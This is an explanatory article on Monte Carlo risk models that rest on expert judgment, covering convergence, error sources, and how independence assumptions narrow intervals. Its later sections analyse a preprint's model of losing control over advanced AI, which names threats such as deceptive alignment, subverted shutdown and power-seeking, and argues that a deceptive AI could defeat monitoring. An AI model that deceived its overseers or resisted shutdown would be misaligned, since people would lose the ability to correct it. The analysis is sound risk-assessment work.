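# Numerical convergence and validity in risk models built on expert judgment

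## How risk models turn expert judgments into probabilities

A judgment-based risk model computes a probability or a loss from inputs based largely on people's judgment rather than measured frequencies. Cost estimators use such models to set budgets for aircraft, foresters use them to judge investments in timber, and researchers have begun to use them to estimate the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do. In each field, an analyst specifies the model's structure, which is how the outcome depends on a handful of uncertain quantities, and elicits ranges or probabilities for those quantities from experts. A computer then samples values from these inputs thousands of times, and the analyst reads a probability off the resulting output distribution.

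### The structure

In the simplest structure, the estimator splits a project into items and adds up their costs. To estimate the probability of an accident, analysts more often draw a tree. An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches forward as each safeguard works or fails. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) illustrates this with a parachute jump in its 2013 glossary of risk terms. The main chute opens or fails, and if it fails, the reserve opens or fails. Only the path on which both fail ends in a casualty. If the main chute fails once in 1,000 jumps and the reserve fails in one of every 100 of those cases, multiplying the two probabilities gives one casualty in 100,000 jumps.

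A fault tree traces a failure back to its causes through AND gates (every cause below the gate must occur) and OR gates (one is enough). In the parachute example, the failure of the reserve leads back to causes such as a tangled chute or a broken rip cord. Analysts often use fault trees to work out the probabilities for the branches of an event tree.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events joined by arrows, in which each event has a probability that depends on the events pointing to it. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) suggest one in which the risk of an AI-enabled cyberattack depends jointly on the AI model's capabilities, the attacker's resources and the target's weaknesses. They warn that the diagram is itself a strong assumption and hard to validate fully. The structure of a tree or a sum is also a strong assumption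 that is hard to validate fully. For example, the parachute tree has no branch for a jumper who strikes the tail of the aircraft, and estimating the two failure rates more carefully would not correct that omission.

### The elicited inputs

With enough records, an analyst could fill in the structure by counting past events. NRC reserves that approach for events frequent enough that dividing occurrences by opportunities gives a reliable estimate. Many of the events that people most want to assess have happened rarely or never. Touzet and colleagues explain that, for AI, historical data are lacking and nobody can build test environments close enough to real-world conditions. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (2010) defends formal elicitation as one of the few options left when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence.

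Expert elicitation is a documented procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from several experts and combining them. NRC distinguishes it from expert judgment in general, which includes one engineer's opinion given over the phone. In the Delphi method, one form of elicitation, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. Organisers may also train the experts in calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur.

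None of this guarantees that the experts know the answer. The software requires a distribution for an input even when the analyst has no reasonable basis for choosing one. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, lists the possible lack of such a basis among the weaknesses of simulation.

### From three values to a triangle

Analysts usually ask the expert for a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. These three values define a triangular distribution, which NASA training slides recommend when there is little or no data because it needs no other inputs.

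An expert judges that each of a project's three items will cost at least 80 million, most likely 100 million and at most 150 million. For each item, the analyst draws a line rising from zero at 80 million to a peak at 100 million, and another falling back to zero at 150 million. The area under the lines between any two costs represents the probability that the actual cost falls between them. The total area must equal 1 because the cost has to fall somewhere in the range, so the height of the peak is 2/(150 − 80), or about 0.029 per million. The part to the left of the peak covers 20/70 of the area. The item therefore has a 29% chance of costing less than its "most likely" value and a 71% chance of costing more, though the expert may never have considered those odds.

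Writing *a* for the lowest value, *m* for the most likely and *b* for the highest, the mean and variance are:

mean = (*a* + *m* + *b*)/3 = (80 + 100 + 150)/3 = 110

variance = (*a*² + *m*² + *b*² − *am* − *ab* − *mb*)/18 = 3,900/18 ≈ 216.7

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 14.7 million.

The triangle turns the expert's three numbers into a complete curve, which assigns a probability to every interval between 80 and 150 million. The expert supplied only the corners, and the straight sides are a convention. The end points are more questionable, since the triangle gives a cost of 151 million zero probability. GAO's *Appendix X*, a table of common distributions from the US Government Accountability Office, concedes that the absolute end points are a drawback but holds that they do not matter in practice, because the triangle goes into a simulation. This is reasonable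 for the middle of the result but less convincing for the extremes, because a simulation cannot draw a value that the triangle excludes. Elsewhere in the same guide, GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods* notes that expert opinion has covered only 60% to 85% of the possible outcomes, and that estimators sometimes widen the ranges to compensate. In this example, that would mean lowering the 80 and raising the 150 before running the simulation.

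### Sampling and the output distribution

Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each uncertain input, computes the result, and repeats this many times, collecting the results. To draw a value, the computer picks a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and finds the value that the input has probability *u* of falling at or below, as Vose Software's *What is Monte Carlo simulation?* describes. For the triangle above, a *u* below 20/70 gives the value *a* + √(*u*(*b* − *a*)(*m* − *a*)), and a larger *u* gives *b* − √((1 − *u*)(*b* − *a*)(*b* − *m*)).

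Suppose the random numbers for the three items are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90. The costs are then 91.8, 108.2 and 131.3 million, so the first trial's total is 331.3 million. The computer stores that total, draws three new numbers and repeats. After 10,000 trials, it sorts the totals. The P10 is the value with a tenth of the totals below it, the P50 is the middle value, and the P90 is the value with nine tenths below it. In general, the P10, P50 and P90 are the values with a modelled 10%, 50% and 90% chance of not being exceeded.

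A model this small does not really need the simulation. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the total has a mean of 330. If the items are independent, meaning that a high cost on one does not make a high cost on another more likely, the variances also add, so the total has a variance of 650 and a standard deviation of about 25.5. The percentiles can also be calculated exactly, and a long simulation converges to the same figures.

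| Million | One item | Total of three independent items |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 80 | 240 |
| P10 | 92 | 298 |
| P50 | 108 | 329 |
| Mean | 110 | 330 |
| P90 | 131 | 364 |
| Highest possible | 150 | 450 |
| Standard deviation | 14.7 | 25.5 |

A manager who added the most likely values would budget 300 million. In the model, the project has only a 12% chance of costing that little, because each item's cost can rise further above its most likely value than it can fall below it. The total would reach 450 million only if all three items reached their maximum costs together, which almost never happens if the costs are independent.

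GAO works through the same calculation for a programme of 32 unmanned aircraft with seven cost elements, from airframe to software. The most likely costs add up to a point estimate of $2.47 billion. Once each element has a triangular distribution, the 50% level is $2.61 billion and the 80% level is $2.79 billion, and the point estimate has about a 15% chance of being enough. Software has by far the longest upper tail, with a most likely cost of $35.5 million per aircraft and a maximum of $52.5 million. Much of the gap between the point estimate and the 80% level therefore comes from someone's judgment of the worst case for software. GAO also points out that such a maximum can combine several risks with a margin that the interviewee added for general uncertainty, and that analysts cannot separate them again from the output.

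### Chance and ignorance

The range from 80 to 150 million combines two kinds of uncertainty about the cost. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation, such as how many days of work the weather will stop. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. For example, the ground under the site is already either rock or clay, but the estimator doesn't know which because no one has drilled there.

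*Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) uses wind on a building to show how the two kinds of uncertainty combine. Wind varies randomly, and more data will not reduce that variation. But engineers estimate its statistics from limited records, and more data will improve those estimates. In the paper's words, they are "looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality". In its simplest calculation, a structure has a mean strength of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the load on it has a mean of 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If strength and load are independent and normally distributed, the load exceeds the strength with a probability of 0.27%. This figure assumes that all four parameters are known. If the mean strength were 45 instead of 50, the same formula would give about 1%, so an engineer who is unsure which value is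 right has two estimates of the failure probability that differ by a factor of nearly four.

Whether an uncertainty is epistemic or aleatory depends partly on the modeler. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. By that test, whether the ground is rock or clay is an epistemic uncertainty for a contractor with a drilling rig and an aleatory one for a bidder who cannot get onto the site.

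A simulation that draws each cost from a single triangular distribution combines variability and lack of knowledge in one curve, which doesn't show how much of the spread a few boreholes would remove. PBL notes that analysts can keep the two apart by running the simulation in two dimensions. This produces a family of curves, and the distance between them shows how unsure the analyst is of any one of them. Combining variability and lack of knowledge also changes what the probability means. Because the project will happen only once, the 10% chance of exceeding 364 million is a degree of belief computed from other degrees of belief, not a record of how often such projects overrun.

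Triangular distributions do not capture all uncertainty. NRC divides the uncertainty in a nuclear risk assessment into parameter uncertainty (the values of the inputs), model uncertainty (how to represent something that experts do not fully understand) and completeness uncertainty (what analysts leave out of the model, knowingly or not). Distributions on the inputs express parameter uncertainty, but NRC treats completeness uncertainty as impossible to quantify.

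### Hertz and the move into business

David Hertz, an operations researcher who joined the consulting firm McKinsey in 1963, brought the method into business. In a 1964 *Harvard Business Review* article, "Risk Analysis in Capital Investment", he argued that companies should use probability distributions in their investment decisions. INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, counts more than a thousand citations of the article.

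Hertz criticized reliance on a single best estimate. In *A Method of Assessing Risk in Forestry Investments*, Engelhard and Anderson (1983) illustrated the problem with an investment whose return depends on six factors. If the expected value of each factor has a 60% chance of occurring, all six occur together less than 5% of the time (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). They then applied what they called the Hertz method to a pine plantation with a harvest after 30 years. Experienced forest managers helped to set the probabilities for costs, the timber values started from 1979 market prices, and the computer calculated the rate of return 10,000 times. A conventional analysis would have predicted a return of about 5.1%. The simulated return was at least that high in 42.7% of the runs, and the investment lost money in 503 runs.

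Engelhard and Anderson acknowledged that these precise figures rested on guessed prices, since nobody can sample a future timber market. The curve computed from those prices was therefore just as subjective. They cautioned that anyone who took the results to represent the real world might be mistaken.

Software later made the sampling easy, but the harder task of obtaining the input distributions and the relations among them remained as difficult as it had been in 1964. *On the assessment of economic risk* (Van Groenendaal and Kleijnen, 1997) reported renewed interest in Hertz's approach because packages such as @RISK and Crystal Ball had made it accessible to inexperienced users. But for large investment projects, it judged the information requirements "formidable" and the results unreliable for that reason.

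Faster computers have made it practical to run many more trials. With 10,000 trials, the percentiles of the three-item project shift slightly from one run to the next because of sampling error, the error that comes from running a finite number of trials. With a few million, the P90 stays at 364 million every time. The extra trials do not change the expert's estimates of 80, 100 and 150, so a stable P90 is not evidence that those estimates are accurate.

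## What a converged simulation shows

A simulation has converged when running more trials no longer changes its result by an amount that matters for the decision. A model's inputs and structure together imply one exact mean, 330 million for the three-item project, and one exact value for each percentile. Under the stricter mathematical definition, a simulated result converges if the probability that it differs from the exact value by more than any chosen amount falls to zero as the number of trials *N* grows. These values are exact only for the model, and the definition does not refer to what the project will actually cost.

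### How quickly sampling error shrinks

The total in each trial differs from 330 million by chance, and when the computer averages many totals, the high ones and the low ones partly cancel. Let *s* be the standard deviation of a single trial. The variances of *N* independent trials add up to *Ns*², so their sum has a standard deviation of *s*√*N*. Dividing by *N* gives the standard error, the typical distance between the simulated mean and the exact one:

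standard error of the mean = *s*/√*N*

Because *N* is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many trials, and getting one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many. In the three-item project, *s* is 25.5 million, so the standard error is about 0.8 million after 1,000 trials and 0.08 million after 100,000.

For a percentile, the analyst counts trials instead of averaging them. Each trial has a probability *p* = 0.9 of falling at or below the exact P90, so the share of trials that do so has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), or 0.3 percentage points after 10,000 trials. Dividing by *f*, the height of the output curve at that point, converts the share into money:

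standard error of a percentile ≈ √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)/*f*

At the P90 of 364 million, the curve's height is about 0.0063 per million, which gives a standard error of about 0.5 million. At the P99 of about 392 million, the curve is much lower because few trials land there, and the standard error is about 1 million. The standard error of the mean in the same run is only 0.25 million.

Practitioners use these formulas to decide when to stop. Under the rule in Vose Software's *How many Monte Carlo samples are enough?*, the user chooses a tolerance and a confidence level, estimates *s* from the first 50 or so trials, and solves for *N*. Estimating the mean of the three-item project to within 0.5 million with 95% confidence takes (1.96 × 25.5/0.5)², or about 10,000 trials. The company's ModelRisk software can apply such a rule automatically, running trials until every chosen statistic is within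 its tolerance. For graphs, the company offers rules of thumb, such as 1,000 to 2,000 trials for a stable histogram. Estimates in the tails need far more trials. Banking rules and credit rating agencies often require the 99.9th percentile, and estimating the probability at that percentile to within 0.01 of a percentage point takes about 384,000 trials.

Vose Software describes these rules as ways of getting "sufficient accuracy". A statistician will read that as closeness to the model's own mean, but a manager could easily think it means closeness to the eventual cost.

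A result can also stop changing before it has converged. In the NRC's parachute example, one jump in 100,000 ends in a casualty, so a simulation of 10,000 jumps has a 90% chance of containing no casualties. If there are none, the estimate and the standard error calculated from those trials are both zero throughout the simulation.

### Sampling, input and structural error

Suppose the expert misjudged the worst case, and the highest value for each item should have been 200 million instead of 150 million. The mean of each item would then be (80 + 100 + 200)/3, or 126.7 million, and the mean of the total would be 380 million. The simulation still converges to 330 million, because its triangles still use 150 million as the highest value. The last column below combines the standard error with this 50 million gap by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

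| Trials | Standard error of the mean (million) | Typical distance from 380 (million) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.55 | 50.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 50.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 50.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.08 | 50.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 50.00 |

Going from 100 trials to a million removes 99% of the sampling error and about 0.1% of the total error.

The total error is the sum of three differences:

- sampling error = simulated mean − the model's exact mean
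- input error = the model's exact mean − the mean of the same model with the right inputs
- structural error = the mean of the same model with the right inputs − the true mean

Suppose a run of 1,000 trials gives a mean of 331 million, and the estimator also forgot a fourth item, site clean-up, which costs 20 million on average. The true mean is then 400 million. The sampling error is +1 million, the input error −50 million and the structural error −20 million, which total −69 million. Of the three, only the sampling error depends on *N*, because it is the only one calculated from the simulated mean. The division between input and structural error is partly a matter of convention, since leaving out an item has the same effect as entering it at zero cost.

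Errors in a model's inputs can produce larger errors in its output. Botchkarev (2015), in *Assessing Excel VBA Suitability for Monte Carlo Simulation*, collected examples from earlier work. In a simulated bank queue, a service time 10% too low made the output 30% too low, and one 10% too high made it 60% too high. In a simulated machine tool, the correct input was a Weibull distribution, which engineers often use for waiting times and lifetimes. Using a normal distribution instead caused an error of 39% in the average delay, and using a lognormal distribution caused an error of 65%. Botchkarev cautions that these percentages apply only to the simulations they come from.

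### The argument from stability

Written out, the inference from a stable output to a reliable model runs as follows:

1. The output stays the same when the analyst adds trials.
2. An unreliable model would give an unstable output.
3. Therefore the model is reliable.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is false. The model with a maximum of 150 million per item is off by 50 million, yet its output converges. It converges faster than the correct model's output, because ranges that are too narrow reduce the spread of the total. With a maximum of 200 million, the total has a standard deviation of about 45.5 million instead of 25.5 million, so the correct model needs about 32,000 trials to reach the precision that the wrong one reaches with 10,000.

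The premise seems plausible because "unreliable" has two meanings. An estimate from 50 trials is unreliable in the sense that another 50 trials would give a different figure. If the word keeps this meaning throughout, the argument works, but it shows only that the sampling error is small.

Probability theory leads to the same conclusion. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the other. A long enough run of this model will converge whether the expert's ranges are right or wrong. A reader who gave the ranges an even chance of being right before the run should therefore give them the same chance after seeing it converge.

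A simulation needs to converge closely enough for the decision it supports. If two runs of the same model give P90s of 350 and 380 million, nobody can rely on either figure or tell whether a change to an input has moved the result. A mean that keeps jumping may also indicate a programming error or an input with an extreme upper tail. But after 1,000 trials, the sampling error in the example is already about a sixtieth of the input error, so an analyst with a spare hour would do better to question the expert about the worst case than to run another million trials. Even a converged model still has to be validated against the world to find out whether it is right about the project.

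### Repeated runs, second programs and smooth curves

Analysts sometimes rerun a simulation with a different random seed, the starting number from which the computer generates its random sequence. The spread of results across seeds measures sampling error directly, but not input or structural error. The spread can also understate sampling error. For example, two simulations of 10,000 parachute jumps have an 82% chance of both producing zero casualties. A flaw in the random number generator can also affect every seed. Botchkarev recounts that RANDU, the standard generator on IBM's 360 and 370 computers, was trusted for years before testers found unacceptable correlations in its output.

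Rebuilding the model in a second program is a form of verification, which tests whether the first programmer implemented the specification correctly. It can also catch software faults. PBL warns, for example, that several Monte Carlo packages, including SimLab and Crystal Ball, give false results if Windows uses a comma as the decimal separator. Two programs that agree have probably avoided such faults, unless they share them. But if both programmers enter a worst-case figure of 150 million that is wrong by 50 million, both programs will contain that error.

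More trials also smooth the output curve and stabilize more digits of the results. PBL lists "hyper precision" among the typical pitfalls of the method: the inputs are often educated guesses, yet the software prints many digits that are "certainly not significant". It also advises against reading much into the exact shape of the output curve, since analysts usually don't know the shapes of the inputs well either. In the three-item project, a few million trials would make the model's mean stable enough to report as 330.0 million. But if the expert would just as readily have given 155 million as the highest value for each item, the mean would be 335 million, so even the third digit carries little information about the cost.

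Scientists also judge a simulation by whether its results fall within the range they expected, according to *Grounds for trust* (2019), a philosophical paper on why people may believe computer simulations. This check is weak in a judgment-based model if the people who expect that range also supplied the inputs.

### Whether precise figures raise trust

PBL also remarks that glossy output looks very professional even when the analysis behind it is poor. It is unclear whether that appearance persuades readers, because the most closely related experiments have mixed results.

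In ordinary conversation, people use round numbers for approximations, so a listener takes 52 to be more exact than 50, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and language models express uncertainty. Listeners have some reason to do so, since Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's estimates tended to be more accurate, and their confidence higher, when they gave more significant figures. Digits in software output don't carry the same information, because software prints as many for a guess as for a measurement.

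Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer studied how people respond to precise advisers. In their first experiment, participants judged supposed geography experts to be more confident when the experts' answers had more digits, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*. In the second, 163 paid participants guessed product prices using suggestions such as "$60" or "$63", then chose who would advise them in later rounds. They preferred advisers who had given more precise figures, InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reported.

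That preference did not carry over to a medical risk calculator. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, showed 3,422 US adults a mock estimate of their lifetime risk of kidney cancer, with zero to three decimal places (from 2% to, say, 2.133%). On a six-point scale of believability, whole numbers averaged 4.35 and figures with three decimals 4.19. When participants compared two estimates side by side, most saw no difference, but 20% thought the figure with more decimals was more scientific, while 11% thought the one with fewer was. The effects are small, but extra decimals can evidently make a figure look more scientific without making it more believable.

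The larger effect of precision may be to distract readers from uncertainty. In *Analysts' EPS Forecasts*, an experiment on forecasts of companies' earnings per share, participants who saw round forecasts rated them as less reliable when uncertainty was high. Participants who saw precise forecasts gave similar ratings whether uncertainty was high or low. If readers of risk models behave the same way, a P90 of 363.8 million could make them less attentive to doubts about the inputs than a P90 of "roughly 360 million". But the effect of precision seems to depend on the format. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) found that, among text forecasts, people trusted the most concrete ones most, but that precision made no significant difference to trust when forecasts were spoken or shown as charts.

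Mathematics can impress people who are not trained to assess it. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate two research abstracts from 0 to 100, after adding a meaningless equation to one of them. The equation raised the rating by 4.7 points on average. The gain was 6.6 points among graduates in the humanities and social sciences, but graduates in mathematics, science and technology showed no such effect (−1.3 points). A simulation may impress lay readers in the same way, though the study tested only an equation.

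People do not consistently favour a computer's advice either. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) notes that some studies find people discount algorithms after seeing them err, while others find people prefer them to human advisers. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) adds that experts in a field are often more averse to algorithms than other people are. Being able to check the advice may matter more than its source. Sah (2013) found that people gave confident but inaccurate advisers low credibility ratings in one study, but that confident advisers were influential regardless of accuracy when feedback was unavailable or costly. Feedback on models of rare events is usually hard to get, because years may pass before anyone can compare the estimate with an outcome.

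None of these experiments varied the number of trials behind a figure or told readers that a simulation had converged, so the claim that convergence itself raises trust is untested. A direct test could adapt the design of *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods*, in which Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues gave two groups identical stock price forecasts but told one group that they came from a human expert and the other that they came from a statistical method. In the new test, every reader would see the same P90, but one group would be told that it was an expert's estimate, another that it came from 100 trials, and a third that it came from a million.

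## How assuming independence narrows the result

The interval around a simulated result should show how much uncertainty in the inputs affects that result. Its width depends on the ranges experts supply and on dependence, the tendency of inputs to be high or low together. In the three-item project, independent costs gave a P10 of 298 million and a P90 of 364 million. If a shared factor such as wages moved all three costs up or down in step, the P10 would be 275 million and the P90 394 million. The triangles and the mean of 330 million would stay the same, but the interval would be 1.8 times as wide.

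The effect is larger in models with more inputs. The June 2026 preprint *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* puts the probability that humans lose control over advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. The paper states that it assumes independence and publishes every input, so readers can use a spreadsheet to calculate how much the assumption narrows the interval.

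### The model behind the 12.8%

The model is a bowtie, a diagram in which a fault tree leads to a central event, here loss of control, and an event tree leads away from it. Six threats can cause the loss of control, each with a base probability and two or three barriers that might stop it. Each barrier has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it is needed.

| Threat | Base probability: low, most likely, high | Barriers and most likely failure probabilities | Path |
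|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 10%, 15%, 20% | Containment 60%, compute controls 40%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.62% |
| Power-seeking | 12%, 18%, 25% | Red-team testing 50%, international governance 55%, compute controls 40% | 1.98% |
| Deceptive alignment (the AI pretends to share human goals) | 15%, 20%, 30% | Corrigibility training 60%, interpretability and monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 2.70% |
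| Loss of corrigibility (the AI can no longer be corrected) | 8%, 12%, 18% | Value-update protocols 55%, interpretability and monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.49% |
| Subverted shutdown | 10%, 14%, 20% | Hardware failsafe 65%, kill switches 60%, compute controls 40% | 2.18% |
| Malicious misuse | 5%, 10%, 15% | Access control 45%, international governance 55% | 2.48% |

The probability of a path is the base probability multiplied by the failure probabilities of its barriers. For the first threat, that is 0.15 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.0162. The probability of losing control is the sum of the six paths:

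P(loss of control) = Σ (base probability × product of barrier failure probabilities)

The sum is 12.4% at the most likely values. Its mean is higher, at 12.9%, because four of the six threat triangles extend further above their peaks than below them.

Adding the paths assumes that the threats are mutually exclusive, which cannot hold at the high ends of the triangles, where the six base probabilities add up to 128%. The error makes little difference, since treating the paths as independent events gives 11.8% instead of 12.4%.

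The model uses triangular distributions for all 23 inputs (six threats and 17 barrier entries). It was run for 1,000 trials in Excel, and separate Python code confirmed the output. The result has a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points across trials, so the standard error of the mean is only about 0.04 points.

The published triangles and formula imply a 90% interval of about 11.1% to 14.8%, slightly wider than the one in the preprint. Sampling error in 1,000 trials is too small to explain the difference, so the spreadsheet behind the preprint may differ from the published table in some detail. Both intervals are less than four percentage points wide.

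### Why independent errors cancel

The formula gives 4.3% with every input at its low end and 30.1% with every input at its high end. As with the 450 million maximum in the three-item project, independent sampling almost never produces a result near either extreme.

The cancelling happens in two stages. Within the first path, the threat has a standard deviation of about 14% of its mean, and the three barriers have about 7%, 10% and 9% of theirs. If all four moved together, these relative errors would roughly add up, to 40%. When they are independent, their squares add instead:

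√(0.14² + 0.07² + 0.10² + 0.09²) ≈ 0.21

One path varies by about 21% of its mean, and the other five vary by 20% to 24%. When the computer adds the six, a high draw on one path tends to offset a low draw on another, so the total varies by only 9%.

Suppose that all the inputs rise and fall together, so that each trial uses the same percentile of every triangular distribution. The median is still 12.8%, but the 90% interval runs from 6.4% to 23.5%. That is more than five times as wide as the published interval, even though the experts, ranges and formula are the same.

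Much weaker dependence also makes a large difference. For a sum of *n* inputs with the same standard deviation *s* and the same correlation *ρ* between every pair:

standard deviation of the sum = *s*√(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

With 23 equally important inputs, a correlation of 0.1, which an analyst could easily dismiss as negligible, multiplies the standard deviation of the result by √3.2, or about 1.8. The preprint's inputs differ in importance, but the effect is similar: by an approximate calculation, the same correlation raises the standard deviation from 1.1 to about 1.9 points.

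There are good reasons to expect some positive correlation. If alignment is harder than experts think, deceptive AI is more likely, and so are failures of alignment techniques, corrigibility training and monitoring. But some inputs could move in opposite directions. Faster AI progress might make power-seeking more likely while also frightening governments into stricter controls. *Towards Puffin* (Gray, De Angelis and Ferson, 2021) shows with a small example how opposite movement narrows a result. If one number lies between 2 and 3 and another between 4 and 5, their product can be anything from 8 to 15, but if a low value of one always comes with a high value of the other, the product stays between 10 and 12. The interval of 6.4% to 23.5% is therefore an extreme case. The independent interval is extreme in a different way, because it requires all these positive and negative links to be absent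 or to cancel out.

The paper's sensitivity analysis came close to identifying this effect. It moved the six base probabilities to their low ends together and then to their high ends together. The result went from about 8.2% to about 17.9%, a range three times as wide as the paper's 90% interval. Moving the threats as a group tests dependence, though the paper presents it as a test of which inputs matter most.

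They attribute the narrow interval to the barriers and the chosen triangular distributions, and conclude that it indicates "robustness in the model's outputs under the given assumptions". That conclusion depends largely on those assumptions. They also read the slight upward skew of the output as a sign that correlated failures could push the risk higher. But a simulation with independent inputs contains no correlated failures, so the skew can only come from multiplying the inputs and from the asymmetric threat distributions.

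Dependence matters most in the tails. Gray and colleagues add five quantities, each known only to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that something bad happens if the total reaches 4.5. With independent uniform distributions, a million trials give a probability of about 0.025%. If the five quantities were perfectly correlated, the total would reach 4.5 whenever they all exceeded 0.9, which has a 10% chance of happening. Assuming independence makes the bad outcome look about 400 times rarer than assuming perfect correlation does.

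### Splitting a risk into more parts

If errors cancel across independent parts, an analyst can narrow an interval by dividing the same risk more finely. Suppose the estimator in the three-item project splits each item into four and divides the old values by four, so that each new item ranges from 20 million to 37.5 million with a peak at 25 million. The lowest, most likely and highest totals stay the same. The next table shows how the simulated total changes if all the parts are independent.

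| Number of parts | Standard deviation (million) | P10 (million) | P90 (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.2 | 275 | 394 |
| 3 | 25.5 | 298 | 364 |
| 12 | 12.7 | 314 | 347 |
| 48 | 6.4 | 322 | 338 |

Splitting every part into four cuts the standard deviation in half. With 48 parts, the project looks predictable to within a few per cent, although nobody has learned anything about its cost.

The same would happen in the loss-of-control model. Dividing each threat into four sub-threats, each with a quarter of the base probability and its own independently drawn barriers, would have reduced the standard deviation from 1.1 points to about 0.6. A reader might well mistake the longer list of threats for a more thorough analysis and think the interval was narrower for that reason.

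Some of this cancelling is real. Good weather at one building site may offset bad weather at another, so a contractor with 48 sites faces a more predictable total than a contractor with one. But if an estimator is too optimistic about every item, splitting the risk into more items does not remove that bias. Splitting a risk helps find causes that a single estimate would miss. It justifies a narrower interval only if the errors in the parts are unrelated.

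### The same barrier in several places

Four barriers account for ten of the model's 17 barrier entries. Compute controls and alignment techniques each protect against three threats, and international governance and interpretability each protect against two. A barrier has the same triangular distribution wherever it appears, but the model draws a separate value for each entry. A single trial might therefore give compute controls a 32% chance of failing against self-improving AI and a 48% chance of failing against power-seeking AI.

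Much of the uncertainty about a barrier is shared across threats, even though the barrier could work better against some than others. For example, nobody knows whether governments will enforce compute controls at all. If each barrier has one unknown failure probability, the simulation should draw it once per trial and use it in every path.

Doing so widens the interval to about 10.7% to 15.2%. The repeated barriers therefore account for only a small part of the difference between the independent and fully dependent results. Most of the difference comes from possible links between different inputs.

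| Assumption about the inputs | Interval | Width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, as published (90%) | 11.3% to 14.4% | 3.1 |
| Independent, recalculated (90%) | 11.1% to 14.8% | 3.7 |
| Each repeated barrier drawn once (90%) | 10.7% to 15.2% | 4.5 |
| All inputs rise and fall together (90%) | 6.4% to 23.5% | 17.1 |
| All inputs at their low or high ends | 4.3% to 30.1% | 25.8 |

Drawing the shared barriers once does not change the mean, because no barrier appears twice in the same path, but the mean does change when the same unknown appears twice in one product. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written by NRC staff and contractors, explains why with the example of a system that fails only if two valves both fail to open. Engineers estimate each valve's failure probability *X*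 from the same pooled data, so an estimate that is too low for one valve is also too low for the other.

If the analyst treats the two estimates as independent, the mean probability of system failure is the square of the mean of *X*, or about 2.3 in a million. If both valves have the same unknown failure probability, it is the mean of the square:

mean of *X*² = (mean of *X*)² + variance of *X* ≈ 6.0 in a million

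Ignoring the shared data underestimates the mean by a factor of 2.7 and the variance by a factor of about 50. Drouin and colleagues also point out that an underestimate can remove a combination of failures from the model, because nuclear analysts discard combinations whose estimated frequency is below a cut-off.

This effect is smaller in the loss-of-control model. If all of its inputs rise and fall together, the mean goes up from 12.9% to about 13.6%.

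### When the barriers themselves fail together

Dependence between the estimates means that if one failure probability is higher than the experts think, others may be too. Multiplying 60%, 40% and 45% to get the probability that all three barriers fail relies on a separate assumption, that one barrier's failure does not make the others more likely to fail. If it does, both the 12.8% and the interval around it are wrong.

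*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, separates out the common cause. Let *q*cc be the probability that one cause defeats both of two barriers, and let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be their failure probabilities when that cause is absent. Then:

P(both fail) = *q*cc + (1 − *q*cc)*q*₁*q*₂

If two barriers each fail 1% of the time independently, both fail together 0.01% of the time. A common cause that disables both with a probability of 0.1% raises the total to 0.11%, eleven times as much. Gray and colleagues recount that the backup generators at Fukushima stood in the same place, so one flood eliminated the redundancy that engineers had planned.

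Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the argument to AI safety. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and once in ten cases if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them to see which case is closer to the truth. Three techniques that fit easily into current training methods share almost all their weaknesses. Early deceptive alignment could undermine at least four of the seven techniques, including one based on interpretability. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument instead of measured failures.

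The independence assumption may be weakest on the deceptive alignment path, because an AI that can fool its trainers may also fool the people monitoring it. In the preprint, multiplying the three failure probabilities on this path gives a 13.5% chance that all three barriers fail. If the barriers failed together as often as those probabilities allow, all three would fail 45% of the time, and the path would contribute 9% instead of 2.7%.

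Measurements of software failures also count against independence. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had AI coding agents write a missile-launch decision program from the same specification. They varied the agent, the model and the programming language, then ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that passed an initial screen. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, against about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

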